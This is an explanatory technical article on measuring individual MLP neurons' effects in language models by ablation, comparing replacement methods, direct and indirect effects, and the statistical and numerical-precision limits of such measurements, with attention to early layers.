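# Attributing behaviour to early-layer neurons by ablation, and why it works poorly

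## What ablating a neuron measures

Neuron ablation tests whether a single neuron in a language model causes something the model does. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, overwrites the neuron's value partway through the computation, lets the computation finish, and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. If the output differs, the neuron contributed to it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls causal interventions of this kind the gold standard for locating the components behind a behaviour. But a common complaint is that ablation works poorly in a model's first layers, where the effects tend to be tiny or erratic.

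The method has a precedent in neuroscience, where lesion studies infer what a brain region does from the abilities that a patient or animal loses after damage to it. Its statistical framework is causal mediation analysis, which Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. The standard example is a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin also affects their health, and the analyst wants to know how much of the drug's effect on their health comes from the aspirin. Vig and colleagues give a neuron the role of the aspirin. In their example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% after "The nurse said that" and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To test a neuron, they keep "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it has under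 "man", and measure how much the ratio changes.

People want to attribute behaviour to individual neurons for practical reasons. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) lists controlling bias and making a model smaller by removing less useful neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a faithful account of the internal computation may help oversight by exposing reasoning steps that the model does not put into words. Neurons are also already part of the model, while the main alternative, features from a separately trained network such as a sparse autoencoder, requires extra training and reproduces the original activations only approximately.

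### Layers, the residual stream and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first looks up a vector for each token, which becomes the starting state of the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and an MLP (feed-forward) block, which works on each position separately.

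In current models, each block receives a normalised copy of the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

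The neurons are inside the MLP block. Following the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with shorter symbols, let x be the normalised stream at one position. A neuron has a vector of input weights k and a vector of output weights v, both fixed after training. Its activation is a single number,

a = g(x · k),

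where g is a nonlinear function, and the neuron adds the vector a v to the residual stream. The block's output is the sum of these vectors over all its neurons. Many recent models have a gate as well, with a second set of input weights q, so that a = SiLU(x · q) × (x · k), where SiLU is a particular smooth nonlinearity. In both designs the neuron is the number a, after the nonlinearity and before the output weights (the "down-projection") act on it. Llama-3.1-8B, a model that recurs in this literature, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in all.

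Measuring at this point matters because g acts on each number separately. This gives the individual coordinates a special status that they lack in the block's output, where a rotated set of axes would describe the same vector equally well. Arora and colleagues compared activations with block outputs on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B and needed about a hundredth as many units when they used the activations.

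Some papers define "neuron" differently. Sajjad and colleagues use it for any single dimension of any component's output. Vig and colleagues use it for a coordinate of a layer's hidden state, and they found the strongest effects in the word embeddings and the first layer. Their finding is only weak evidence against the complaint that ablation works poorly on early-layer MLP neurons, because a coordinate of the hidden state carries contributions from everything before it, including the word itself.

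### The effect of an ablation

Let m(x) be some measure of the model's output on input x. If a researcher replaces the activation a with another number ã, the neuron's effect on that input is the measure after ablation minus the measure before:

E(x) = m(x | do(a = ã)) − m(x).

The "do" comes from the mathematics of causation and means that the researcher has forced the value, regardless of what the earlier layers computed. The replacement might be zero, the neuron's average, or its value on some other prompt, and the choice can change the result. The token position can too, because a neuron has a separate activation at every token. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count each pairing of neuron and position as its own unit, which gives 2.7 billion units for a 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B.

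Researchers usually report an average of E(x) over many inputs, in which positive and negative effects can cancel. A neuron that shifts the output by +1 on half of the inputs and by −1 on the other half has an average effect of zero, the same as a neuron that does nothing. Kramár and colleagues define a unit's true contribution as the absolute value of the average, which allows this cancellation. Their fast estimate of the same quantity averages the absolute values, which prevents it.

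Three output measures are common.

- **Loss** is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If ablation raises it, the neuron was helping.
- **Logit difference** is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, for instance "are" minus "is" after "The parents". Here a negative effect means that the neuron favoured the right answer.
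- **KL divergence** compares the whole probability distribution before ablation, p, with the one after it, q, by summing p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)) over all tokens t. It is zero if nothing changed and positive otherwise, so it has no direction.

An effect can be small on one of these measures but not on another. Suppose a model has only two possible continuations, "are" and "is", and ablating a neuron lowers the logit of "are" by 0.3. The table shows the effect on each measure for a prompt where the model starts out confident and one where it is undecided.

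| Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Change in loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.7 | +0.016 | 0.002 |
| 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.161 | 0.011 |

The neuron does the same thing both times, yet the change in loss is ten times larger on the undecided prompt. Some of the variation between inputs can therefore come from the measure rather than the neuron. Logit difference is less prone to this because components add to the residual stream, and logits are close to a linear function of it. This is one reason why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust logit difference most where measures conflict. However, it misses a neuron that raises both answers' logits equally, and it can improve merely because the ablation lowered the wrong answer's logit. KL divergence detects both kinds of change, but it also registers changes unrelated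 to the behaviour under study.

### Direct and indirect effects

The quantity E(x) is the total effect: the researcher changes the neuron and the model recomputes everything after it. Some of that change reaches the output without passing through any later component, and this part is the direct effect. To measure it, the researcher changes the neuron but holds every later attention and MLP block at its original output. The indirect effect is what arrives through those later blocks. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, set out these definitions for language models and derived the direct effect on the logits. Adapted to a single neuron at the last token position, and with logit difference as the measure, it is

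(ã − a) × v · (u₁ − u₂) / σ,

where u₁ and u₂ are the columns of the unembedding matrix for the two answers (with the learned scale of the last normalisation folded in) and σ is the number by which that normalisation divides. So long as σ stays fixed, the logits are a plain sum of contributions, and the total effect is exactly the direct effect plus the indirect one.

In reality, σ changes slightly when the neuron does, but for most neurons this hardly matters. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) compares neurons' effects on the loss with σ free to change and with σ frozen, and reports no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The exceptions are a few "entropy neurons", which act mainly by changing σ.

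Vig and colleagues use the same terms differently. Their intervention is the edit to the text, from "nurse" to "man", and their indirect effect is the part of the edit's influence that flows through the neuron. That corresponds to the total effect as defined here, with the replacement value taken from the edited prompt.

Nearly all of the effect of ablating an early-layer neuron should be indirect. Early layers are roughly the first quarter of a model, or layers 0 to 7 in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating a neuron in layer 2 alters the residual stream that all 58 blocks in the 29 later layers receive, whereas a neuron in the last layer has no blocks after it.

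Token position matters even more. The model computes its prediction from the residual stream at the final token, and only attention moves information between positions. An early-layer neuron at any earlier token therefore has zero direct effect on that prediction and can influence it only through at least one later attention block. In a 1,024-token prompt, this is true of 1,023 positions. Accordingly, Kramár and colleagues found that the median ratio of direct to total effect across all their units was zero.

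The evidence at the final token is less clear. McGrath and colleagues ablated the layers of a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model one at a time, at the final position, on 1,209 factual prompts. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, but these were whole attention or MLP layers, not neurons. Kramár and colleagues did measure neurons. Among those with any direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77, but this figure pools all layers. The ratio is probably much lower for early neurons, though neither study measured that.

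An indirect effect is harder to interpret than a direct one. The formula above gives the direct effect using only the neuron's own weights, its change in activation and σ. The indirect effect also depends on how dozens of later blocks process the altered stream on that particular prompt, and they may enlarge the change, shrink it or compensate for it.

### Three claims about early layers

The complaint about early layers runs together three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

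One claim is that single early-layer neurons have small effects. An early layer can still matter as a whole, and Zhang and Nanda (2023) note in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task. Testing the claim about single neurons requires a stated output measure and some idea of the smallest effect it can detect.

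A neuron's effect varies between inputs. A neuron could have a large effect on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest, and its average effect would be small despite the large effect on those prompts. Researchers have to look at the distribution of effects across prompts to see this.

Whether a behaviour counts as spread over many neurons depends on the comparison. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 units to reproduce subject-verb agreement almost perfectly, counting a neuron again at each token position. That is a tiny share of the model, but still far too many for any single one to account for the behaviour. Arora and colleagues do not report how many of the 200 were in early layers.

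Any of these claims can hold without the others. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, describe six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model prefer words beginning with a vowel after "an". Two are in early layers (2 and 5) and the others are in layers 8 to 14. Setting any one of the six to zero does almost no damage. Setting all six to zero gives a median KL divergence of 4.99, above the 0.7 the researchers require to call a group necessary, while zeroing six random neurons barely changes most predictions. The behaviour therefore depends on very few neurons, but removing one has little effect because they are redundant. The effect of removing all six also varies with context, and is small in stock phrases such as "to give you an example".

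Some of the groups that Shilov and colleagues found lie entirely in early layers. Eight neurons in layers 0 and 1 detect the adverb ending "-ly". After "two independent normally", the model predicts "distributed" with near certainty, but without those neurons it predicts "variables" with a probability of 0.99.

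## Choosing what to put in the neuron's place

Shilov and colleagues ablated their neurons by setting them to zero. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) calls this the most common form of ablation. There are several alternatives, and two researchers who use different methods can correctly ablate the same neuron on the same prompts and still disagree about whether it has any effect.

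### Five replacement values

In the table, ã is again the replacement, and a(x) is the neuron's activation on input x.

| Replacement | Formula | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | ã = 0 | What happens if the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream |
| Mean | ã = μ, the average of a(X) over a dataset | Whether the neuron's departures from its average matter |
| Resample | ã = a(X′), with X′ drawn at random from a dataset | Whether the neuron's value has to fit the input |
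| Counterfactual | ã = a(x′), with x′ a matched prompt that calls for a different answer | Whether the neuron carries the difference between the two prompts |
| Optimal | ã = a*, the constant that does the least damage on average | How well the model can do without information from the neuron |

An MLP neuron set to zero adds nothing to its layer's output, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the rest of the model. The main exception is a model trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training so that the model learns to work without them.

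The trouble comes from neurons whose average activation is not zero. Any activation can be written as its average plus a remainder, a(x) = μ + δ(x). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, explains that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). The study still uses zero ablation, but as a deliberately aggressive test of whether a group of heads is necessary at all, not as a faithful estimate of what the heads do in normal operation.

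The result of mean ablation depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the word "nurse", and a researcher computes its mean over prompts that all have "nurse" in the same position. The mean at that position is 5, so the ablation changes nothing and the neuron appears to have no effect. The mean over ordinary text would be close to 0, and replacing the activation with that value would remove the signal.

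Resampling replaces the neuron's activation with one it produced on a different input, so the value is never artificial. However, that value carries information about the other input, and it varies from draw to draw, which adds noise to the measured effect.

Counterfactual patching replaces the neuron's activation with its value on a matched prompt that differs in one respect. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives the example of a prompt such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", which the model should complete with a number above 89. In the matched prompt the first year is 1801, so nearly any ending is valid. Whatever the neuron contributes to both prompts cancels out, which isolates the comparison of years but hides everything else the neuron does for the prediction.

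The two prompts also have to line up token by token. "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of" do not, because the extra word shifts every later token by one position. Patching from the second prompt into the first would overwrite the activation at "city" with the one from "a". Another problem is that a matched prompt resembles the original, so its activation may still hold useful information about the original. Li and Janson therefore class the method as a partial ablation. The other four methods are total ablations because their replacements don't depend on the input.

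These methods also differ in how much they change the neuron's activation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes zero, mean and resample ablation as uncontrolled doses of a counterfactual change, and illustrates this with a neuron in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B.

### A neuron that rarely fires

If a neuron's activation is 5 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, its mean activation is 0.05. Zero ablation lowers the activation by 5 on tokens where the neuron is active and leaves it unchanged on the rest. Mean ablation lowers it by 4.95 on the active tokens and raises it by 0.05 on the rest.

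Resampling both removes true activations and inserts false ones. The neuron is active on 1% of tokens, and 99% of the random replacements are 0, so resampling removes a true 5 on 0.99% of tokens. By the same arithmetic, it inserts a false 5 on another 0.99%. On the remaining 98.02%, the replacement equals the original. The neuron was therefore inactive on half of the tokens that resampling changes, and any damage there comes from a signal that the researcher added.

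A second neuron, by contrast, always stays near 2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Zero ablation lowers its activation by about 2 on every token, which removes a constant offset unrelated to any particular behaviour. Mean ablation typically changes it by only about 0.1. The table gives the average squared change in activation for both neurons.

| Replacement | General formula | Rarely active neuron | Neuron resting near 2 |
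|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Var(a) + μ² | 0.25 | 4.01 |
| Mean | Var(a) | 0.2475 | 0.01 |
| Resample | 2 Var(a) | 0.495 | 0.02 |

Zero ablation disturbs the resting neuron sixteen times as much as the rarely active one, while mean ablation disturbs it about one twenty-fifth as much as the rarely active one. If the two neurons had equally large output weights, and the later layers were equally sensitive to both, a researcher would rank them in opposite orders under the two methods.

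The replacement also determines how much positive and negative effects cancel in an average. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and each unit of activation raises the logit difference by w. Zero ablation then has an average effect of −0.05w, although the effect on each active token is −5w. With mean ablation, the average effect is exactly zero for any w, because the small increases on silent tokens cancel the large decreases on active ones. Resampling also averages to zero over enough draws. Real models are not this linear, so the cancellation is rarely complete, but it is still a good reason to report active and silent tokens separately. This takes more inputs the more rarely the neuron fires.

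The different replacement methods sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that knocking out five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. The difference is within the variation between samples of the data. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found similar patterns with counterfactual, mean and zero replacement when they ablated large sets of MLP neurons.

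In image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means, the reverse of what one might expect. A plausible explanation is that many of these units, like the rarely active neuron above, are inactive most of the time, so zero is a normal value for them and the mean is not.

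### The case for resampling

*Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) argues most strongly for resampling. It tests an explanation of a model by resampling the activations that the explanation treats as unimportant, and it makes three objections to zero and mean ablation.

They argue that both methods take the model outside the range of states it normally enters, and do so in an unprincipled way. They give the example of a component whose output is a point in two dimensions, where neither the origin nor the average of the points has to be near any point the component actually produces. For a single neuron, the strength of this objection depends on the neuron. The rarely active neuron outputs 0 almost all the time and never outputs 0.05, so the objection applies more to 0.05 than to 0.

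Their next objection is that the effect on performance can be arbitrary. Imagine a model that predicts a number, and a component that is irrelevant on the data under study. Suppose fixing the component at its mean makes the predictions larger, which training never corrected because the component never sits at its mean. If the model's predictions on this data are usually too high, mean ablation makes them worse and the component looks useful. If they are usually too low, ablation improves them and the component looks harmful.

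Chan and colleagues also object that substituting a constant removes variation that the model may depend on. In their example, a model trained with dropout has three components. It normally uses M1 and M2, but if dropout sets M2 to zero, M3 takes over and does almost as well. Zero ablation of M2 also activates M3, so M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling gives M2 a wrong value instead of zero, so M3 stays inactive and performance falls. Chan and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat unrealistic.

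Whether this last case counts against zero ablation depends on the claim being made. Zero ablation correctly shows that the model would lose very little without M2, but it would be wrong to conclude that M2 is irrelevant to the model's behaviour, as resampling shows. Attributing a behaviour to a neuron can be a claim about how much the model would lose without the neuron or about whether the neuron plays any part in the behaviour, and papers do not always specify which.

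Resampling also puts the model in an abnormal state. Li and Janson note that the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine a neuron's value. So although a resampled activation is ordinary on its own, nearly any intervention on one component produces a combination of values that has never occurred in the model.

The choice of replacement can also create an apparent effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies circuits, small subnetworks that can perform a task when everything outside them is ablated. With resampling, circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs the researchers had extracted them from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model, but with mean ablation it was not significant in any. With zero ablation it disappeared, though this is weaker evidence because zeroing 71–95% of the connections had already reduced the larger models' accuracy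 to almost nothing. The researchers concluded that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from specialisation in the circuits.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson begin by asking how well the model could have done without the component. They distinguish two ways a replacement does harm. Deletion removes information about the input that later computation needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information. This either makes the model treat the input as a different one or conflicts with what the remaining components carry, which leaves later layers in a state that training did not prepare them for.

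Removing a component's information can change a model's output much less than replacing it with wrong information. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, relies on one component to tell them apart, and is always certain of its answer. If the component's information is removed, the best the classifier can do is assign 50% to each class, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. This measures how much the component's information contributed. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong answer, so the divergence is infinite and doesn't measure that contribution.

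Optimal ablation fixes a component at the constant that changes the model's predictions least, to keep spoofing as small as possible. Let g(a) be the average KL divergence, over a task's inputs, between the original predictions and the predictions with the component fixed at a. The optimal constant a* minimises g, and g(a*) is the component's importance.

No other total ablation can do less damage than setting the neuron to a*. Zero and mean ablation each set a to one value, so their damage is g at that value. Resampling picks a at random, independently of the input, so its damage is an average of values of g, which cannot be below the minimum. Any damage above g(a*) is spoofing by definition, since a constant that carries no information about the input does less damage. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

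They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the counterfactual prompts they replaced the names with other random names.

| Replacement | Mean damage (KL divergence) | Optimal damage as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
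|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the measured damage was about nine times as large with zero ablation as with optimal ablation, and three times as large with mean ablation. The ranking of components varied less between methods than the size of their effects did, except that the ranking from zero ablation agreed only moderately with the one from counterfactual patching. Counterfactual patching and optimal ablation gave similar results for a typical component, but the average damage was eight times higher with counterfactual patching, so a minority of components must account for most of that gap.

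The difference between the two tasks also suggests that mismatched tokens cause spoofing. Resampling did relatively little damage on the task about years, where all prompts follow one template, so a random prompt differs only in its subject and years. It did much more damage on the task about names, where the prompts follow several templates, so a random prompt may differ at almost every position.

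Optimal ablation is biased too. It measures the smallest damage that any constant can cause, which makes weak components look weaker. For the rarely active neuron, suppose the damage on each token grows with the square of the change in activation, and the output is a hundred times as sensitive to the neuron on active tokens as on silent ones. The best constant is then the average activation weighted by sensitivity, about 2.5. Fixing the neuron there does half the damage of fixing it at 0, but it gives every token half of the neuron's signal. If the output were equally sensitive on all tokens, the best constant would be the ordinary mean.

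Li and Janson also acknowledge that some components always convey definite information, so no constant is neutral for those components. They add that tuned constants may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, though they think this unlikely for complex tasks.

### Peak ablation and the reward-model comparison

Pochinkov and colleagues propose peak ablation, which uses a constant that takes less computation to find. It sorts a neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest one. They suppose that a neuron has a default value, usually zero, and departs from it when it detects something. Peak ablation gives sensible values for both neurons above, about 0 for the one that is rarely active and about 2 for the one that usually stays near 2. It would work less well for a neuron with two common values, since it can use only one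 of them.

They ablated random groups of neurons, in steps of 10%, until none were left. Mistral 7B predicted 60.1% of next tokens correctly when intact. Ablating half of its neurons reduced accuracy to 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means, 48.0% with zeros and between 18% and 27% with resampling. The ranking differed in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, where peak ablation did best with 50% of neurons ablated but worse than both mean and zero ablation with 90% ablated. In an image model, peak, mean and zero ablation were statistically indistinguishable.

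Resampling's poor results are weak evidence about resampling from ordinary text, because Pochinkov and colleagues took their replacement values from random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model. They also studied only coordinates inside the attention blocks, leaving out MLP neurons because the nonlinearity favours positive activations and makes the analysis harder. Most of the attention neurons had distributions centred on zero, where peak, mean and zero ablation are nearly the same, so the differences between these methods could well be larger for MLP neurons.

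*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) studies MLP neurons in reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that training can favour the better ones. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models from six base models, on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both, and ablated the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation.

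Accuracy varied more with mean ablation than with zero ablation in 17 of the 18 combinations of base model and training data. Across all 18, it ranged from 6.7% to 79.4% with mean ablation and from 48.4% to 68.0% with zero ablation. Tanwar and Atanasova therefore used zero ablation for the rest of their work.

Stable results are a weak argument for zero ablation, because a method that reliably breaks the model will also produce them. Many of the zero-ablated models scored close to 50%, which is about what guessing would give. Selecting neurons by their average activation favours those with large constant offsets, for which zero and mean ablation differ most.

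The results for mean ablation are strange too. Lost information alone should not push accuracy far below 50%, so 6.7% suggests that the replacements reversed the model's preferences, or perhaps produced ties that counted as errors. Part of the instability may come from how Tanwar and Atanasova define a neuron's activation, which in models with a gate is the output of the gate alone. Fixing that output at its mean still lets the factor it multiplies vary with the input, whereas fixing it at zero makes the neuron's whole output zero. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the GPT-2 models, which have no gate, showed the same pattern.

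### What changes in the early layers

None of these comparisons isolates single MLP neurons in early layers. Li and Janson pool results for whole heads and blocks from all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, Pochinkov and colleagues do not separate their random groups by layer, and the neurons in the reward models were mostly in late layers. The single neurons that Ahmad and colleagues examine most closely are in layers 18 to 38. We can still infer some consequences for early neurons from how the methods work.

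With counterfactual patching, many early neurons have an effect of zero by construction. Attention only brings in information from earlier positions, so activations before the first changed token are identical in the two prompts, and patching them changes nothing. After the changed token, a layer 0 neuron's activation can differ only because of what the attention block in that layer has brought forward. Measurable effects therefore tend to concentrate on the changed token. In the example about years, a neuron that recognises the word "ended" may be essential to the prediction and still score close to zero, because "ended" is in both prompts.

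An average over the task's own prompts can fail in the same way. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each token position, and in a one-template task most positions always hold the same word. At those positions, an early neuron that responds mainly to the current word has nearly the same activation in every prompt, so replacing that activation with the mean changes almost nothing. An average over general text would reveal the neuron's contribution, but it would also remove information unrelated to the task, such as the fact that the word is "ended". A large effect would therefore not show that the neuron is specific to the behaviour.

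Zero ablation, by contrast, is more likely to overstate a neuron's role. If an early neuron has a constant offset, zeroing the neuron removes that offset and alters the input to every later block. This can produce a large total effect that doesn't reflect how the neuron responds to the prompt. Optimal ablation would avoid this, but it needs a separate search for each neuron, and the first eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B contain 114,688 neurons.

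A histogram of the neuron's activations takes little compute and largely settles which replacement value to use. If the neuron is usually at 0, zero ablation is a reasonable default, and mean ablation should give nearly the same result on the active tokens. If it usually rests at another value, its mean or most common activation over general text is a safer replacement. In that case, a large effect under zero ablation that disappears under mean ablation suggests that the effect came from removing the neuron's usual offset. If mean ablation does little damage but resampling does a lot, the likely cause is that resampling activates the neuron on tokens where it is normally silent.

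## Telling a real effect from noise

A measured effect can be wrong even with a sensible replacement value. A neuron's effect differs between inputs, so the average over a small sample may be far from the average over many. The result can also change with the choice of calibration data, the texts used to compute mean activations and score neurons. Computers round numbers at every step, which can hide a very small effect or create a false one. Larger samples help with variation between inputs, but they don't correct for unrepresentative data, and they only sometimes average out rounding error.

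### How many tokens an average needs

If the effects on n independent tokens have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their mean is

SE = s / √n.

The standard error is roughly how far the measured mean tends to be from the true mean. A mean three standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

The rarely active neuron from before fires on 1% of tokens. If zero ablation raises the loss by 0.1 whenever it fires, the mean effect across all tokens is 0.001 and the standard deviation is almost 0.01. The mean then reaches three standard errors at about 900 tokens, and the neuron fires on only nine of these on average.

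Now suppose that firing helps the prediction in 60% of cases and hurts it in 40%, each time by 0.1. The mean effect falls to 0.0002 while the standard deviation stays at about 0.01, and the researcher needs about 22,500 tokens. In general, if the neuron fires on a share p of tokens, and b is the share of firings that help minus the share that hurt, the requirement is

n = 9 × (1/(p b²) − 1).

Doubling the size of each effect also doubles the standard deviation, so the size cancels out of the formula. Testing a weak neuron therefore takes as many tokens as testing a strong one, as long as rounding error is negligible.

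| Share of tokens on which the neuron fires | Tokens needed if firing always helps | Tokens needed if it helps in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891 | 22,491 |
| 10% | 81 | 2,241 |
| 25% | 27 | 891 |

For some models 1% is probably too low. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that neurons in Gemma-2-2B exceed an activity threshold on 10–25% of tokens.

Zero ablation changes nothing on tokens where the neuron doesn't fire, so a researcher can skip them. One run over the text without ablation records when every neuron fires. For the neuron that helps in 60% of cases, about 216 firings are enough, though finding them still takes about 21,600 tokens of text.

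These figures are optimistic because they assume that tokens are independent. Tokens from one passage share a topic and style, and ablating an early neuron at one token can change the loss at many later ones. If the effects at tokens in the same 128-token passage have a correlation of only 0.02, about 3.5 times as many tokens are needed. The simplest remedy is to average the effects within each passage and treat that average as one observation.

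Testing many neurons calls for a stricter threshold. If none of the 114,688 neurons in the first eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B had any average effect, about 310 would still pass a threshold of three standard errors by chance. To expect only one false positive, a researcher would need a threshold of about 4.45 standard errors, and detecting an effect of the same size would then take 2.2 times as many tokens.

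Picking the neurons with the largest measured effects also exaggerates those effects, because some were large by chance. The usual protection is to measure again on fresh data. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) did this for medical language models in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*. They set all of a neuron's output weights to the same magnitude but kept their signs. After screening neurons on one set of exam questions, they tested about 500 per model on another set and kept those whose effect was more than two standard deviations above the average for random neurons. Assuming that the effects of random neurons are roughly normally distributed, they estimate that at most 18–27% of the neurons they kept in each fine-tuned model were false discoveries. In the four base models, the selected neurons barely differed from random ones on fresh questions.

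### Averaging absolute effects

Averaging the absolute value of each effect prevents cancellation. The neuron that helps in 60% of cases then scores 0.001, the same as one that always helps, and 900 tokens are enough for both. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* takes this approach, using absolute changes in loss and a dataset of 25,600 tokens. This score measures how much a neuron affects the predictions, but not whether it improves them.

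This score is biased upward, because random errors cannot cancel either. If the error on each token is normally distributed with standard deviation τ, a neuron that does nothing has an expected score of about 0.8τ. With τ = 0.001, that neuron scores 0.0008 and the neuron above scores about 0.0018 instead of 0.001. More tokens make both scores more precise but do not reduce the bias. A better correction is to subtract the score produced by a sham change, one too small to matter.

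### The choice of calibration data

Even when each average is well determined, the list of important components can depend on the sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact effects for the connections between components in GPT-2 small. Across inputs, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. By the formula above, only three inputs are needed to put such a mean three standard errors from zero. The relative variation is much larger for the neuron that fires on 1% of tokens, where the standard deviation is ten times the mean.

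Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new samples from the same data and searched for the important connections using each one. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of their combined connections. Part of this instability comes from the search's gradient-based estimates, which are noisier than exact effects. Another likely cause is that many connections score close to the cutoff, so a small change in the data moves them across it.

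A ranking can repeat across samples and still be a poor guide to which parts of a model matter. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked the rows of a model's weight matrices, each of which produces one output value, by several measures of importance, using 8 text samples and then 128. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 8-sample and 128-sample rankings had a correlation of 0.994 for average activation and 0.913 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network. Average activation was nonetheless much worse at identifying unimportant rows. When they set the 30% of rows that each method ranked lowest to zero, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose to 139,874 with average activation and 830 with relevance propagation.

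### Rounding error and the measurement floor

Most researchers run large models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps about eight significant binary digits, compared with 24 in float32. In bfloat16, neighbouring values between 4 and 8 are 0.031 apart, so if a neuron changes an entry of the residual stream from 5 to 5.01, rounding may remove the change. Between 16 and 32, the spacing is 0.125, so rounding may hide larger changes in logits of that size.

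Pythia-70M, a small model, is an extreme case because its logits have a median of 1,061. Near that value, bfloat16 can only represent multiples of 8, while the top two logits typically differ by 0.73. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that this rounding raises the model's loss from 4.55 to 6.68. Storing only the weights in bfloat16 and doing the arithmetic in float32 gives a loss of 4.56, so nearly all of the increase comes from the bfloat16 arithmetic.

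The measurement floor is the smallest effect a researcher can tell apart from rounding error. It can be estimated by changing the batch size, the number of texts the model processes at once, because this alters the rounding. Repeating the same run usually doesn't. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that changing the batch size moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B by about 1.3% in bfloat16. In float32, at the end of the prompt, nearly all of them stayed identical to the last bit. An ablated run and its baseline should therefore have the same batch size. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, put an unmodified copy of the prompt in every batch for comparison and still found discrepancies of up to 0.125–0.5 logits in bfloat16, depending on the model.

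Rounding can inflate small effects as well as hide them. *Where to Approximate* (2026) tracks how perturbations spread through models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images. For perturbations below 1% of the activation's size, the share that survived downstream in float32 was typically 0.35 times the share in bfloat16. For perturbations of 5% or more, results in the two formats agreed. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, attributes 75–90% of one simple measure of activation differences to rounding in bfloat16. Comparisons between paired conditions still held because both conditions contained the same amount of rounding error.

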